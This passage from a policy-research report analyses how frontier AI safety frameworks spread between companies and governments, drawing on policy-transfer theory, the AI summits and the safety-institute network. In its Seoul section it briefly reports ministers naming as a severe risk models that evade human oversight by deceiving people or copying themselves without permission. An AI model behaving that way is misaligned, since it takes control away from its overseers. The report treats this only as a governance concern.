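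Cases in the middle of the continuum are hard to rank. An EU member state must carry out a directive, but its ministers took part in approving it. Benson and Jordan therefore call it debatable whether such transfer is coercive, and later researchers introduced labels such as "semi-coercive". Bulmer and Padgett compare the EU with the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, which attach conditions to their assistance. They argue that the practices are similar, except that EU states constrain themselves to build trust in joint policy, whereas donors constrain the governments they assist.

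Some scholars treat bargaining as a separate category. *Policy transfer in critical perspective* divides transfer into voluntary, negotiated and directly coercive forms. *Politics, Power and Policy transfer* makes a similar division by type of power: mutual influence, weighted bargaining, and coercion or conditionality. A government that accepts aid on agreed terms has consented in some sense, but its consent means less if it was by far the weaker party. The same article includes international conferences and policy summits among the settings that can produce programmes for negotiation with national governments. The AI summits belong in the middle category, bargaining, because governments negotiate the summit texts and then interpret them at home.

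### How free and how rational

James and Lodge doubted that policy transfer was a distinct process. They also objected that the continuum conflates how rational the adopter is with how free it is. It runs from lesson-drawing, which is a way of thinking, to imposition, which is a relationship of power, but a government can reason well or badly whether or not it is coerced. Benson and Jordan noted in 2011 that James and Lodge's criticisms of the distinction between voluntary and coercive transfer remained unanswered, although researchers still used the distinction.

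Separating the two questions gives a table with four cells. The ministries in it are hypothetical, and each is considering a rule based on a frontier safety framework.

| | Free to refuse | Under outside pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Weighs its options | Ministry A compares several company frameworks, looks at how they have worked in practice and adopts the parts that its own staff could check | Ministry B learns that a larger country will sell it advanced chips only if it regulates the security of model weights. It estimates the cost of refusing and adopts the least demanding rule that will satisfy the seller |
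| Takes a shortcut | Ministry C has three weeks until a summit and adopts the best-known framework because neighbouring countries have done so | Ministry D faces the same demand about chips and translates the seller's own regulation, without asking whether anyone at home could apply it |

On the continuum, Ministry A would be at the lesson-drawing end, Ministry C slightly further along, and Ministries B and D close to imposition, with no distinction between the two. Ministry C's haste would thus count as a step towards coercion, though nobody has pressured it. Ministry B would be far from Ministry A, though B's officials reasoned just as carefully as A's.

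These differences should affect fidelity. Ministry A will probably produce an emulation, because it adjusts the template to what it can enforce. Ministry B has good reason to write a working rule on weight security, which the seller will check, but little reason to add evaluations or a halt condition. Ministry C might copy a whole framework or adopt only its vocabulary. Ministry D will have a close copy on paper, but it may not work in practice.

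These expectations are inferences from the table, though research on coerced transfer gives some support to the last one. Benson and Jordan cite evidence that demand for a policy may not last when outsiders created that demand, because entrenched interests resist the policy openly or by subterfuge. A government could therefore have adopted a text freely or under pressure, whether the text follows its model closely or departs from it.

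The table has a weakness too, because outsiders can rarely observe either dimension directly. Ministries have an incentive to present a decision made under pressure as their own, and a hurried copy as the result of careful review.

### The four mechanisms of diffusion

Research on diffusion asks why a policy spreads across many countries. Its standard list has four mechanisms. Gilardi and Wasserfallen define three of them by what influences policymakers: the success or failure of policies elsewhere (learning), the policies of places that compete with theirs for resources such as investment and taxable income (competition), and a sense that a policy is appropriate (emulation, called "conformity" here). The fourth is coercion, in which powerful countries or international organisations enforce adoption.

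Three of the mechanisms fit the table fairly easily. Ministry A is learning in the fullest sense, Ministry C is conforming, and Ministries B and D face coercion. Gilardi and Wasserfallen add that late adopters are more likely to conform, because each adoption makes the policy look more normal to the next government.

Competition is harder to classify as voluntary or pressured, because nobody makes a demand, yet a government that ignores its rivals may lose investment. A country that requires developers to halt dangerous projects might worry that they will move somewhere more lenient, and this worry would favour weaker rules. Competition can also lead to stricter rules. In what researchers call the California effect, car makers met California's strict emission standards because they did not want to lose the Californian market. A large market with strict AI rules could influence developers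 elsewhere in the same way.

Gilardi and Wasserfallen exclude coercion from their list of diffusion mechanisms because they define diffusion as interdependent policymaking. They argue that a coerced government passively translates outside pressure into policy, so its motives no longer matter. Ministry B is a counterexample. It chose among several possible responses by cost, and its choice of a weak rule over a strong one can't be explained without its motives.

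Blatter, Portmann and Rausis (2021) make a broader criticism in *Theorizing policy diffusion*, calling the four mechanisms a patchy set. Researchers compiled the list from existing studies instead of deriving it from a theory, and Blatter and colleagues find it lopsided. Learning, competition and coercion all assume that governments calculate their interests, so only emulation covers norms and identity. Only coercion deals with unequal relationships.

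Each term also covers several different processes. "Learning" can mean that an official revises a belief in light of new evidence, or that a community of experts jointly establishes what counts as knowledge. "Competition" obscures the possibility that countries whose policies affect one another will agree on a joint standard. "Coercion" can mean that a dominant state informally imposes its preferences, or that a union sets legal conditions for joining. Blatter and colleagues regard these as quite different, because a union's conditions reflect what a common market needs to function and not one state's arbitrary interests. The difference is smaller than they suggest if powerful members wrote the union's rules to suit themselves. Blatter and colleagues propose replacing the list with four motives (interests, rights, ideology and recognition), which they derive by crossing the two dimensions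 on which the old list was unbalanced.

Studies of diffusion commonly use indicators such as geographic proximity, joint membership of an organisation and the number of earlier adopters. Blatter and colleagues' most practical objection is that these indicators do not correspond to particular mechanisms, and that researchers have used the same indicator as evidence for different ones. This matters for AI because several governments have linked their safety institutes, the state-backed bodies that test advanced models, in an international network. If two members adopt the same test, their membership alone does not show whether one learned from the other, conformed to the rest or gave in to a stronger partner. Aydin, in *Understanding how policymakers respond to problems by learning from abroad*, describes the same difficulty for a single borrower, whose foreign-inspired policy may result from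 a trade deal, automatic imitation or real learning.

One mechanism can also replace another over time. PoliSciData summarises a study by Morin and Gold of intellectual property law in 121 developing countries over more than 14 years. In that summary, coercion often started the change, but its direct influence faded as contracts, socialisation and regulatory competition became more important. If AI rules follow a similar course, the reason a government first adopted a rule may differ from the reason it keeps it.

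### Who presses whom

In AI policy, "pressure" refers to at least three relationships, and the continuum was designed for only one, in which one government or international body pressures another.

Governments also press companies. Britain asked companies for their policies in 2023, and California required developers to publish a framework. Neither is evidence of coerced transfer, which depends on whether the government adopting a policy was free to reject it. California's law took away some of the developers' freedom by turning a practice that companies had invented into a legal duty, but the adopter was California, whose legislature was entirely free to reject the law.

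Finally, companies can influence governments in several ways, including through their expertise. Officials who consult outside specialists and developers, as British officials did in 2023, can reject the advice they get, but they may not know enough to write an alternative. Their situation is closer to bounded rationality than to coercion.

Market access gives a developer stronger leverage. A company can withhold a model from a country or release it there late, so a government that wants the model has a reason to soften its rules. That would be conditionality, with a company in the role a lender usually plays. Lobbying falls between voluntary and pressured transfer, since a lobbyist may offer only arguments or may hint at lost investment.

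Scholars disagree about how much pressure private actors can exert. *Politics, Power and Policy transfer* lists transnational corporations among the actors that can use "hard" or "soft" power on policymakers. Benson and Jordan, citing Stone, report that non-state actors seem to work mainly through persuasion and voluntary transfer. Both may be right, because many non-state actors are think tanks and foundations that have nothing to withhold from governments, whereas a frontier developer controls a product that governments want. But neither work studies AI developers, so it is plausible but not established that their leverage through market access leads to weak rules.

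Companies can also ask their own government to press a foreign one. CCIA, an American technology trade association, sent its *Letter to USTR on Pending Korean Legislation*, dated 2 November 2026, to the Office of the United States Trade Representative, which negotiates trade agreements and investigates foreign trade practices. *South Korea's Antitrust Regime Burdens American Innovators* (Nicastro, Balbontin and Kim, 2026), published in October 2026 by the think tank ITIF, relays complaints from American technology firms and urges US policymakers to demand fair treatment for them. According to the report, the average South Korean antitrust surcharge on an American company between 2016 and 2025 was 21 times the average for a Korean one, or three times if penalties for abuse of a dominant position are excluded. The report concerns antitrust law, but companies could just as easily ask their home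 government to press a foreign one over AI rules.

### Trade pressure on South Korea

South Korea is a well-documented case of American trade pressure on digital regulation. In January 2026 President Trump threatened to raise tariffs on Korean cars and other goods from 15 to 25 per cent, blaming the Korean legislature for failing to pass a law on investment in the United States. *Trump's tariff threats leave Korea awash in speculation, short on answers* (Lee, 2026) reports that the American embassy had written to the Korean government about two weeks earlier, warning that its digital regulations could harm American companies. Experts suspected that the regulations had contributed to the threat. The Korean trade ministry confirmed the letter but denied that its content was directly connected to the two countries' investment deal.

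In February the US Supreme Court struck down Trump's broad tariffs, and his administration turned to Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. It lets the trade representative investigate foreign practices that burden American commerce and respond with tariffs or other restrictions. An investigation can have an effect without ending in tariffs. The Korea Herald's *Why Korea faces another US tariff fight* reports that five of the ten investigations completed since 2017 led to enforcement, while the rest had other outcomes, including negotiation and monitoring. Kim Tae-hwang, a professor of international trade at Myongji University, described Section 301 as a pressure tool that strengthens Washington's bargaining position.

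The Korea Herald's *US Section 301 probe puts Korea’s digital rules in spotlight* lists the Korean measures that might attract attention, including a bill on dominant online platforms, limits on exporting detailed maps, proposed network fees for large content providers, a law against disinformation, and fines on Google and Apple over app payments. South Korea's general law on AI, the AI Basic Act, is not on the list. The pressure appears to have affected drafting in at least one case, because lawmakers had considered splitting the platform bill in two to ease tensions with Washington.

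The tariffs that followed were imposed for other reasons. The United States imposed one set because it judged that South Korea and dozens of other economies did too little to keep out goods made with forced labour. In November it announced another set on 14 trading partners over industrial overcapacity. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea retains 15 percent tariff cap for now, brushes aside U.S. warning* reports that the American case against South Korea concerned cars, semiconductors and petrochemicals. South Korea kept its 15 per cent tariff ceiling, though the United States warned that the rate could rise to 25 per cent. A senior South Korean trade official said the government was not considering any abrupt change in industrial policy.

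The Korean episode is evidence of trade pressure on digital rules, but not of any threat or tariff aimed at AI safety rules. It does not show whether the United States has pressed the EU or other governments over their AI laws.

The continuum covers pressure to adopt a policy but leaves out pressure not to adopt one. In the disputes over digital regulation, Washington wanted South Korea to hold back. Similar pressure on an AI law, if it succeeded, would lead to a weaker law or none. Someone comparing a weakened law with the developer template would see that it departed from the template and might conclude that the government had freely chosen to adapt it, when the government had wanted a stricter rule.

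### Institutions and fidelity in the European Union

Bulmer and Padgett make the most specific predictions about how a transfer's setting affects its result. They argue that governments reproduce a policy more closely when strong common institutions connect them to its source. They divide EU policymaking into three modes. In hierarchy, EU bodies apply law that takes precedence over national law. In negotiation, member states agree on a common rule, often based on the existing practice of one of them. In what they call facilitated unilateralism, each state keeps control of its own policy, and the EU only helps them exchange information about their policies.

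The table uses "near-copy" for their "emulation", "hybrid" for their "synthesis", "inspiration" for their "influence" and "failure" for their "abortive transfer".

| Mode | What strengthens or weakens transfer | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | The authority of EU bodies, the density of rules, and the availability of sanctions or incentives | Near-copy to hybrid |
| Negotiation under majority voting | No single state can veto the model; works best if negotiators treat the matter as a shared problem | Near-copy to hybrid |
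| Negotiation under unanimity | Any state can block or dilute the model; more so if each bargains for its own interests | Hybrid to failure |
| Facilitated voluntary exchange | Treaty objectives, specific guidelines, measurable benchmarks and frequent contact between officials | Inspiration to failure |

The evidence for hierarchy comes largely from the European single market. In the *Cassis de Dijon* case, the European Court of Justice ruled that goods lawfully sold in one member state should normally be acceptable in the others. Member states had to follow that principle, and the European Commission built a new approach to market rules on it. The Commission also used its power to stop state subsidies. French governments resisted, but lost one case in court and backed down in others. Within a few years, French officials took a large body of European rules for granted.

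Transfer was looser when the EU acted through directives, which set a goal and let each state write its own law to achieve it. How closely states copied depended considerably on the wording. Telecommunications directives specified what national regulators had to do, while the electricity directive left more open, and national electricity systems varied more. The EU's superior legal authority was not enough to produce close copies when the text was vague. In Italy, opponents and institutional barriers blocked transport reforms altogether.

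In negotiated transfer, Bulmer and Padgett report that the great majority of near-copies occurred under majority voting. One example is a rule on waste water and nitrates that closely followed a Danish plan. But member states with different systems of industrial relations bargained for years over works councils, and the eventual directive offered three options: a German model, one like those of France, Italy and Belgium, and a Scandinavian one.

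There were exceptions in both directions. In 1984 the member states unanimously adopted a directive on industrial emissions that was largely German law. A German official in the Commission had been told to translate that law into "Euro-speak". Ten years later the states used majority voting for a directive on packaging waste, but the German and Dutch model still failed. Bulmer and Padgett attribute both outcomes to the style of negotiation, since the states treated emissions as a common problem but bargained hard over packaging.

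The negotiating style may only reflect how far apart governments were at the start, since they cooperate more easily on a shared problem when they already want similar things. The style is also easier to identify after the outcome is known. The voting rule is a better basis for prediction because anyone can look it up beforehand.

Voluntary exchange produced the least transfer. EU officials had developed a culture of cooperation over many years of joint work on policing and migration, but national asylum procedures still differed widely. In employment policy, governments submitted annual plans, which EU bodies and other governments reviewed against common guidelines. Many governments repackaged existing policies to fit the guidelines, and few set measurable targets. Some ideas spread, such as keeping older employees in work, but they came from several countries at once and followed no single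 model.

Bulmer and Padgett call their cases illustrations because they lacked the space for a comprehensive review, and they chose some policy areas for their reputation as rich or poor in transfers. They also found their test of voluntary exchange unsatisfactory because they could not measure how institutionalised each area was. They remark that member states choose voluntary coordination for sensitive subjects on which they would not accept binding rules. The weak results may therefore stem from the disagreements that led governments to choose a weak method, and a stronger method might have done no better.

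The hypotheses are also harder to apply outside the EU. Hierarchy in the EU depends on treaties, a court whose rulings override national law, and governments that mostly accept its authority. No comparable court or commission governs frontier AI worldwide. The EU's negotiations also produced binding rules, whereas an AI summit ends in a text that governments can ignore. The models in Bulmer and Padgett's cases came from member states or EU bodies, while the developer template came from companies that have no vote in such negotiations.

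### Predictions for frontier AI

With those reservations, the hypotheses lead to different expectations for the settings in which governments have dealt with frontier safety practices.

A summit declaration needs the consent of every government that signs it, so it most closely resembles negotiation under unanimity. The text will probably be a hybrid at best. Governments that disagree tend to settle on what all of them can accept, which probably means naming the risks and recommending tests while leaving thresholds and halt conditions vague. Halt conditions are the most likely to be left vague because they could stop a company in a signatory's own country. After the summit, each government decides alone what to do at home, as in voluntary exchange, so domestic effects should range from inspiration to nothing. The industrial emissions directive suggests that governments could still adopt a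 strong text, despite their vetoes, if they see frontier AI as a shared problem.

A network of AI safety institutes is closer to voluntary exchange from the start. Its members are likely to share vocabulary and perhaps testing methods without adopting a whole framework. Specific guidelines, measurable benchmarks and regular contact should strengthen the effect, although experience with employment policy suggests that some members will merely describe existing work in the network's terms. Most institutes also lack regulatory powers, so even one that accepted the complete template could carry out little more than the evaluation step.

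Binding law should lead governments to copy a policy most closely, but only where it binds them as well as companies. The EU comes nearest to this because its AI Act is a regulation, which applies directly in every member state and leaves less room for national variation than a directive does. Member states are therefore likely to stay close to the EU text, especially where it is specific. How closely that text and its code of practice follow developers' own safety practices depends on the negotiations that produced them.

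A national or state legislature outside such a system faces no higher authority, and Bulmer and Padgett's three modes do not cover it. Bulmer and Padgett set aside "policy shopping", in which a government borrows on its own initiative, as when Britain took elements of its child-support policy from Wisconsin. Similarly, the British document of October 2023 reproduced the core sequence of the company frameworks although no treaty or court required it, so a lack of outside obligation does not by itself predict low fidelity. The hypotheses would be weakened if governments wrote thresholds, safeguards and halt conditions into domestic rules mainly because of a summit declaration or an institute network. A close copy in a Korean or Californian statute would not be evidence against them.

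## What summit commitments predict

Governments have held four AI summits since November 2023, at Bletchley Park, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and all four produced texts that are not legally binding. If Bulmer and Padgett's findings on voluntary exchange hold here, these texts should spread the vocabulary of frontier safety and a general endorsement of testing, but little of the core sequence. Governments should be more likely to keep precise promises that someone reports on than vague ones. Evidence against this prediction would include a halt condition agreed by many governments, or a vague, unmonitored promise that governments kept.

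### Bletchley and Hiroshima

Twenty-eight countries and the EU agreed the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November 2023. The signatories included the United States and China (James and Suleiman, *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI*, 2023). *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) assigns developers of frontier AI a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, to be met through safety testing, evaluations and "other appropriate measures". It also encourages them to be open about their plans to measure, monitor and mitigate harmful capabilities. On the grid applied earlier to the British guidance, this passage earns the grade "named" for evaluation, safeguards and accountability, but it has no thresholds or halt condition.

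Five days before the summit, the British government had published that guidance, which had working content for all four steps of the core sequence. As host, Britain could have proposed the same content to its guests. The declaration covered the same topic, but it needed the agreement of 28 governments and the EU rather than Britain alone. The comparison is imperfect because a declaration of principles would be less detailed than a set of drafting instructions even if one government wrote both. Still, the difference is what one would expect if consensus removes the parts that could stop a company.

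The G7 countries instead addressed developers directly. In their Hiroshima Process code of conduct, published two days before the Bletchley summit opened, they asked organisations that build advanced AI to evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life, disclose their governance policies and protect model weights. The code includes a general warning against systems that pose unacceptable risks, but no threshold for determining which systems do.

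In February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, added a reporting framework, which is a questionnaire where developers can describe how they apply the code. Reporting should strengthen a voluntary code, but this one sets no thresholds, so developers cannot report whether they have crossed one. They can use the code's headings to describe what they already do, much as EU governments repackaged existing employment policies in their annual plans.

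### What sixteen companies promised in Seoul

On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine were based in the United States (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI), two in South Korea (Naver and Samsung), two in the United Arab Emirates (G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute), and one each in Canada (Cohere), France (Mistral AI) and China (Zhipu AI). Each promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, in France.

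AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, reproduces the text. It has eight numbered commitments, and the first four contain the core sequence:

1. The company assesses a model's risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
2. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate mitigation. It explains how it chose them and gives examples of situations in which a model would pose such a risk.
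3. It explains how it will choose and apply mitigations that keep risks within the thresholds.
4. It carries on developing or deploying a model only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the thresholds. "In the extreme", if no mitigation can achieve that, it does not develop or deploy the model at all.

The other four commitments concern continued investment in these methods, internal roles and resources, public transparency, and an explanation of how outsiders take part.

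The thresholds in Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks depend on what a model can do. Under the Seoul commitments, a company may also define thresholds by estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model. Suppose that two companies' models give equally dangerous advice about a pathogen. If one company releases its model because it concludes that its filters bring the risk back below its threshold, and the other holds back because it concludes that its own filters are too weak, both have kept the commitment. The company writes the threshold and decides whether a model has breached it, although the text requires that it be possible to assess a breach and mentions independent evaluators and governments as possible sources of evidence.

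Zhang and colleagues call the promise not to proceed a strong pre-commitment that puts emergency prevention ahead of commercial pressure. The promise covers development as well as release, which several company frameworks still do not. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also welcomed it, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, but said that formal regulation would have to back it. His reservation seems right, because a company can avoid the halt by setting a high threshold or judging its own mitigations generously.

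*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, describes the Seoul commitments as drawing inspiration from frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. In this report's terms, the eight commitments are a complete emulation, since all four steps have working content and depend on one another. The document as a whole is a hybrid, because its preamble also lists eight "current best practices", such as red-teaming and labels for AI-generated audio and images, which closely follow the commitments developers made to the White House in July 2023.

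### What the governments promised

The governments signed separate texts, which the Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) collects. Leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed the Seoul Declaration and an annex on cooperation in safety science, which announced an ambition to develop a network of institutes. In the declaration, the leaders "note" the companies' commitments, while they "support" the operation of the Hiroshima code and "welcome" the OECD's updated AI principles. Diplomats choose such verbs with care. Noting a promise does not oblige a government to enforce it or to adopt a similar rule.

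Ministers from 27 countries and the EU went further the next day. In their statement, they said severe risks could come from models able to give meaningful help to non-state actors seeking chemical or biological weapons, or able to evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. The ministers recognised that governments have a role in promoting external evaluations and identifying thresholds. They planned to work with companies, academics and civil society on those thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the summit in France.

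The table grades this Ministerial Statement beside the companies' text.

| Element | Companies' commitments | Ministerial Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Working content: each company sets, explains and illustrates its own | Named: a plan to identify thresholds of severe risk |
| Model weight security | Named: "robust" controls for unreleased weights | Absent |
| Deployment safeguards | Working content: mitigations tied to the thresholds | Named: "appropriate safeguards", such as human oversight |
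| Halting deployment | Working content: no deployment if risk cannot stay below the thresholds | Absent |
| Halting development | Working content: the same rule | Absent |
| Full elicitation | Absent | Absent |
| Timing of evaluations | Working content: always before deployment | Named: attention to risk throughout the life of a system |
| Accountability | Working content: assigned roles, resources and public reporting | Named: transparency and external evaluation |
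| Updating | Working content: public updates with reasons | Absent |

No element of the Ministerial Statement has working content, so on the grid it is a label alone, although it came with a promise of content to follow. The missing halt condition matters most because it changes the purpose of a threshold. When a company's model crosses a threshold of intolerable risk, the company has to reduce the risk or stop. The ministers wanted to identify where a risk becomes severe without mitigation, but attached no consequence to crossing that point. Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, made the same distinction in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, saying that companies would establish thresholds "beyond which they won't release their models" and countries would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe".

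The two texts were meant to complement each other. Companies promised to take input on their thresholds from their home governments "as appropriate" and to align the thresholds with relevant international agreements their governments had joined. Chemical and biological weapons treaties existed, but no international agreement specified how capable an AI model could safely be. The ministers' proposals could have filled that gap. Without them, each company has only its own judgement and its competitors' documents to use in setting thresholds.

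Endorsing the promise required very little of governments, because the duty to stop fell on companies, and mostly on foreign ones. Only five of the 27 countries (the United States, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, Canada and France) were home to one of the sixteen companies. The other 22 would have needed thresholds mainly to decide which foreign models to admit. Most of them would probably cite the commitments in speeches and guidance and leave the thresholds to developers.

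A legislature that wants to do more can also take the easy step of requiring companies to publish a framework and keep to it. This would turn the Seoul promise into a legal duty without officials having to decide how much risk is too much. The law would reproduce the procedure of the company frameworks, but companies would still set the risk threshold, the most important number in them.

### Paris and New Delhi

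France renamed its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit and broadened its focus to include innovation and investment. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defence and security think tank RUSI, reports that President Macron announced €109 billion in private investment and that discussions of risk were "not so much deprioritised as excised". Participating organisations presented company safety frameworks in hotels around the city rather than at the summit. In *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, RUSI called the meeting a setback for managing AI risk worldwide.

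The Paris statement acknowledged the voluntary commitments of the earlier summits but added no thresholds or halt conditions. *From Turing to Tomorrow* notes that China signed it after staying out of the Seoul Declaration. The United States and Britain did not sign, although Britain had co-hosted the Seoul summit, whose results the Paris statement should have taken up.

The number of signatories grew again in New Delhi a year later. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports that 86 countries, including the United States and China, and two international organisations signed. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later total of 91 countries and organisations. The declaration calls secure and trustworthy AI "foundational to building trust", but Daily Sabah found no concrete commitments in it. Its preamble, which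 the Embassy of India in Belgrade published in *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), is mainly about sharing the benefits of AI.

Companies also made promises in New Delhi, where the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026) describes them as bringing together leading frontier companies and Indian developers. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* lists two voluntary commitments, one on evidence about how people use AI in practice and the other on evaluations in more languages and cultural settings. These evaluations have a different purpose from those in earlier commitments. It is useful to test whether a model works well in Tamil, for example, but no safeguard or halt depends on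 the result.

The larger number of signatories might partly explain the thinner content, since a text for 86 countries has to suit more interests than one for 27. It cannot be the only reason, because the Bletchley Declaration had about as many signatories as the Seoul Ministerial Statement, but only the Seoul statement mentioned thresholds. China's absence from the Seoul text may have made it easier to be specific. Each host also chose its own theme. France and India wanted summits about investment, access and development, and the texts from their summits focused on those subjects.

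### Who kept the promises

Most of the sixteen original signatories published a framework, but fewer included everything they had promised. The figures below combine METR's list of signatories with the framework contents in its December 2025 comparison. Two of the twelve frameworks in that comparison are from Magic and NVIDIA, which joined the commitments later and so aren't among the sixteen.

| Result | Companies | Number of the original sixteen |
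|---|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | 10 |
| Framework has capability thresholds | All ten except Cohere and Naver | 8 |
| Framework has a condition for halting deployment | All ten except Cohere | 9 |
| Framework has a condition for halting development | Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | 6 |
| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung | 2 |
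| Published no framework | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 4 |

Many of the frameworks were published around the deadline. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an update to the expert assessment that governments commissioned after Bletchley, dates over half of the twelve frameworks to 2025. METR (2025) had counted all twelve by March of that year, so at least seven appeared within about three months. At most two of these were Magic's and NVIDIA's, so at least five came from original signatories. xAI had only a draft at first.

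The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, graded the sixteen companies just after the deadline. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, reports that six complied fully, four complied partially and six fell short. Even the companies that complied got low grades. *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), a press release reprinted by Journal of Cyber Policy, lists an F for six companies and a B-minus for Anthropic, the best grade. The project found every company's risk thresholds vague, including those of OpenAI and Microsoft.

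*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found the same weakness with a different method. The paper, by Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks between 8 and 34 per cent, and every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for drastic steps like pausing development, and several measured risk relative to their competitors. The criteria came from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and are stricter than the Seoul commitments, so a low score doesn't prove that a company broke its commitments. The low scores do cast doubt on whether companies met the Seoul requirement that it should be possible to tell whether a model has breached a threshold.

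Companies thus did better on the part of the promise that anyone could check by visiting a website on a given date than on the part that takes judgement to assess. Implementation is harder still to verify. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) reports that, of five signatories with frameworks, two had substantially implemented them, one was still doing so, and the extent of implementation was unclear for the other two. The favourable ratings drew on the companies' own answers to a survey.

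The signatories had also promised to explain publicly any change in their approach. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected 43 versions of the twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 individual commitments across twelve revisions. Of the changes, 75 per cent weakened or removed a commitment. The companies' own accounts of their revisions failed to identify 30 per cent of the material changes on a lenient standard and 64 per cent on a strict one. A language model did the first round of coding and no second person coded independently, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. But it took no fine coding to find that xAI published no account at all for four successive revisions, which is hard to reconcile with the promise to explain changes publicly. Anthropic has published a full marked-up comparison with every revision of its policy since version 2.2.

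Nobody appears to have published a comparable scorecard for the governments, so it is unknown how many of the 27 countries worked on thresholds after Seoul. Judging by RUSI's description of the Paris summit, any proposals are unlikely to have received much attention there. The clearest later step by a signatory is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which METR quotes. Developers who follow it are expected to define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. This goes beyond the Ministerial Statement. But because developers still define the tiers and the code implements the EU's own AI Act, it is neither a shared international threshold nor good evidence that the Seoul pledge led to one.

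The contrast between companies and governments fits the prediction. Both made promises in the same city in the same week, with the same summit as their deadline. Each company had to produce its own document, and outsiders tracked compliance company by company, while the governments had jointly promised "proposals" that no particular ministry had to write. The difference may also be partly because one company can approve a policy more easily than 27 countries can agree on one.

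### Would the companies have acted anyway?

The Seoul summit cannot explain the three frameworks that came before it, and the EU was already preparing its own legal requirements. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) notes that the EU's draft code of practice would require signatories to have a framework with essentially the same core elements. A company that expected to sign the code therefore had a reason to write a framework whether or not it had attended the summit.

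Companies outside the Seoul list made similar promises. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* describes voluntary commitments by 17 Chinese developers to define "realistic safety risk baselines" and to manage risk throughout development and deployment. This may be evidence that developers were moving in the same direction without a summit, or that the Seoul text had become the standard model to imitate, and the dates are consistent with both explanations.

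*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) argues that the summits drove action by empowering safety teams inside AI companies and encouraging companies to work together. This is plausible, since a safety team can more easily get management to approve a document that the company has promised to two governments by a fixed date. But the memo does not compare these companies with any that made no such promise, and it treats the Paris summit as still to come, so it could not include what the companies delivered there.

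The timing of the frameworks is better evidence. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft all answered the British request in October 2023 without publishing a framework, and all three had one by March 2025. At least seven frameworks came out close to the Paris deadline, whereas their dates should have been scattered if companies had simply published when they were ready. New frameworks then stopped appearing. The companies that missed the deadline faced no second one, and Zhu's corpus, from September 2026, still covers only twelve developers.

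A deadline can bring forward something a company would have done anyway. The summit seems to have led several companies to publish their frameworks earlier, though perhaps by only a few months. Some of the seven would probably have published later in 2025 because of the EU, and those that remained silent may never have intended to publish. Evidence from later years is less useful for judging the summit's effect. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) describes companies as moving from voluntary commitments towards specific requirements in development, evaluation and deployment, but by then California and the EU had begun to attach legal duties to the frameworks.

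The deadline gave later officials more company frameworks to draw on, whatever its effect on each company. A ministry looking for an example to follow in May 2024 could compare three detailed frameworks, all from American companies or their subsidiaries. By March 2025 it could also consult frameworks from companies in Canada, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

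## What the network of safety institutes predicts

Britain launched the first AI safety institute around the Bletchley summit of November 2023, and a year later nine countries and the EU linked their institutes in an international network. The institutes' staff run tests together and compare results, which is much closer contact than ministers have at a summit.

Bulmer and Padgett's account of voluntary exchange predicts that institutes will copy one another's evaluation methods quite closely, sometimes down to the settings of a test. They should copy much less of the rest of the core sequence, because most of them lack regulatory powers. The prediction would be wrong if members adopted no common methods, or if the network agreed on a threshold and on what happens when a model crosses it.

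### Copying the institute and copying the practices

A government that founds an institute on the British model borrows an organisation from another government. The institute also borrows part of the developer template if it writes the companies' testing practices into public guidance. Either kind of borrowing can happen without the other. Britain recommended responsible capability scaling before its institute opened, and a country could open an institute that publishes nothing about dangerous capabilities.

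The design of the institutes changed a good deal as the idea spread. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, the think tank CFG's comparison of six bodies in 2024, describes the British institute as a "startup within government". The American one was part of an existing standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Singapore gave the role to its Digital Trust Centre, which dates from 2022, before the British institute was founded, and so cannot be a copy of it. The EU gave the role to the AI Office, whose main job is to enforce the AI Act, and CFG concluded that the office was not really a safety institute. On the scale used here, the American and Japanese institutes are emulations of the British one, while Singapore's and the EU's bodies are closer to hybrids.

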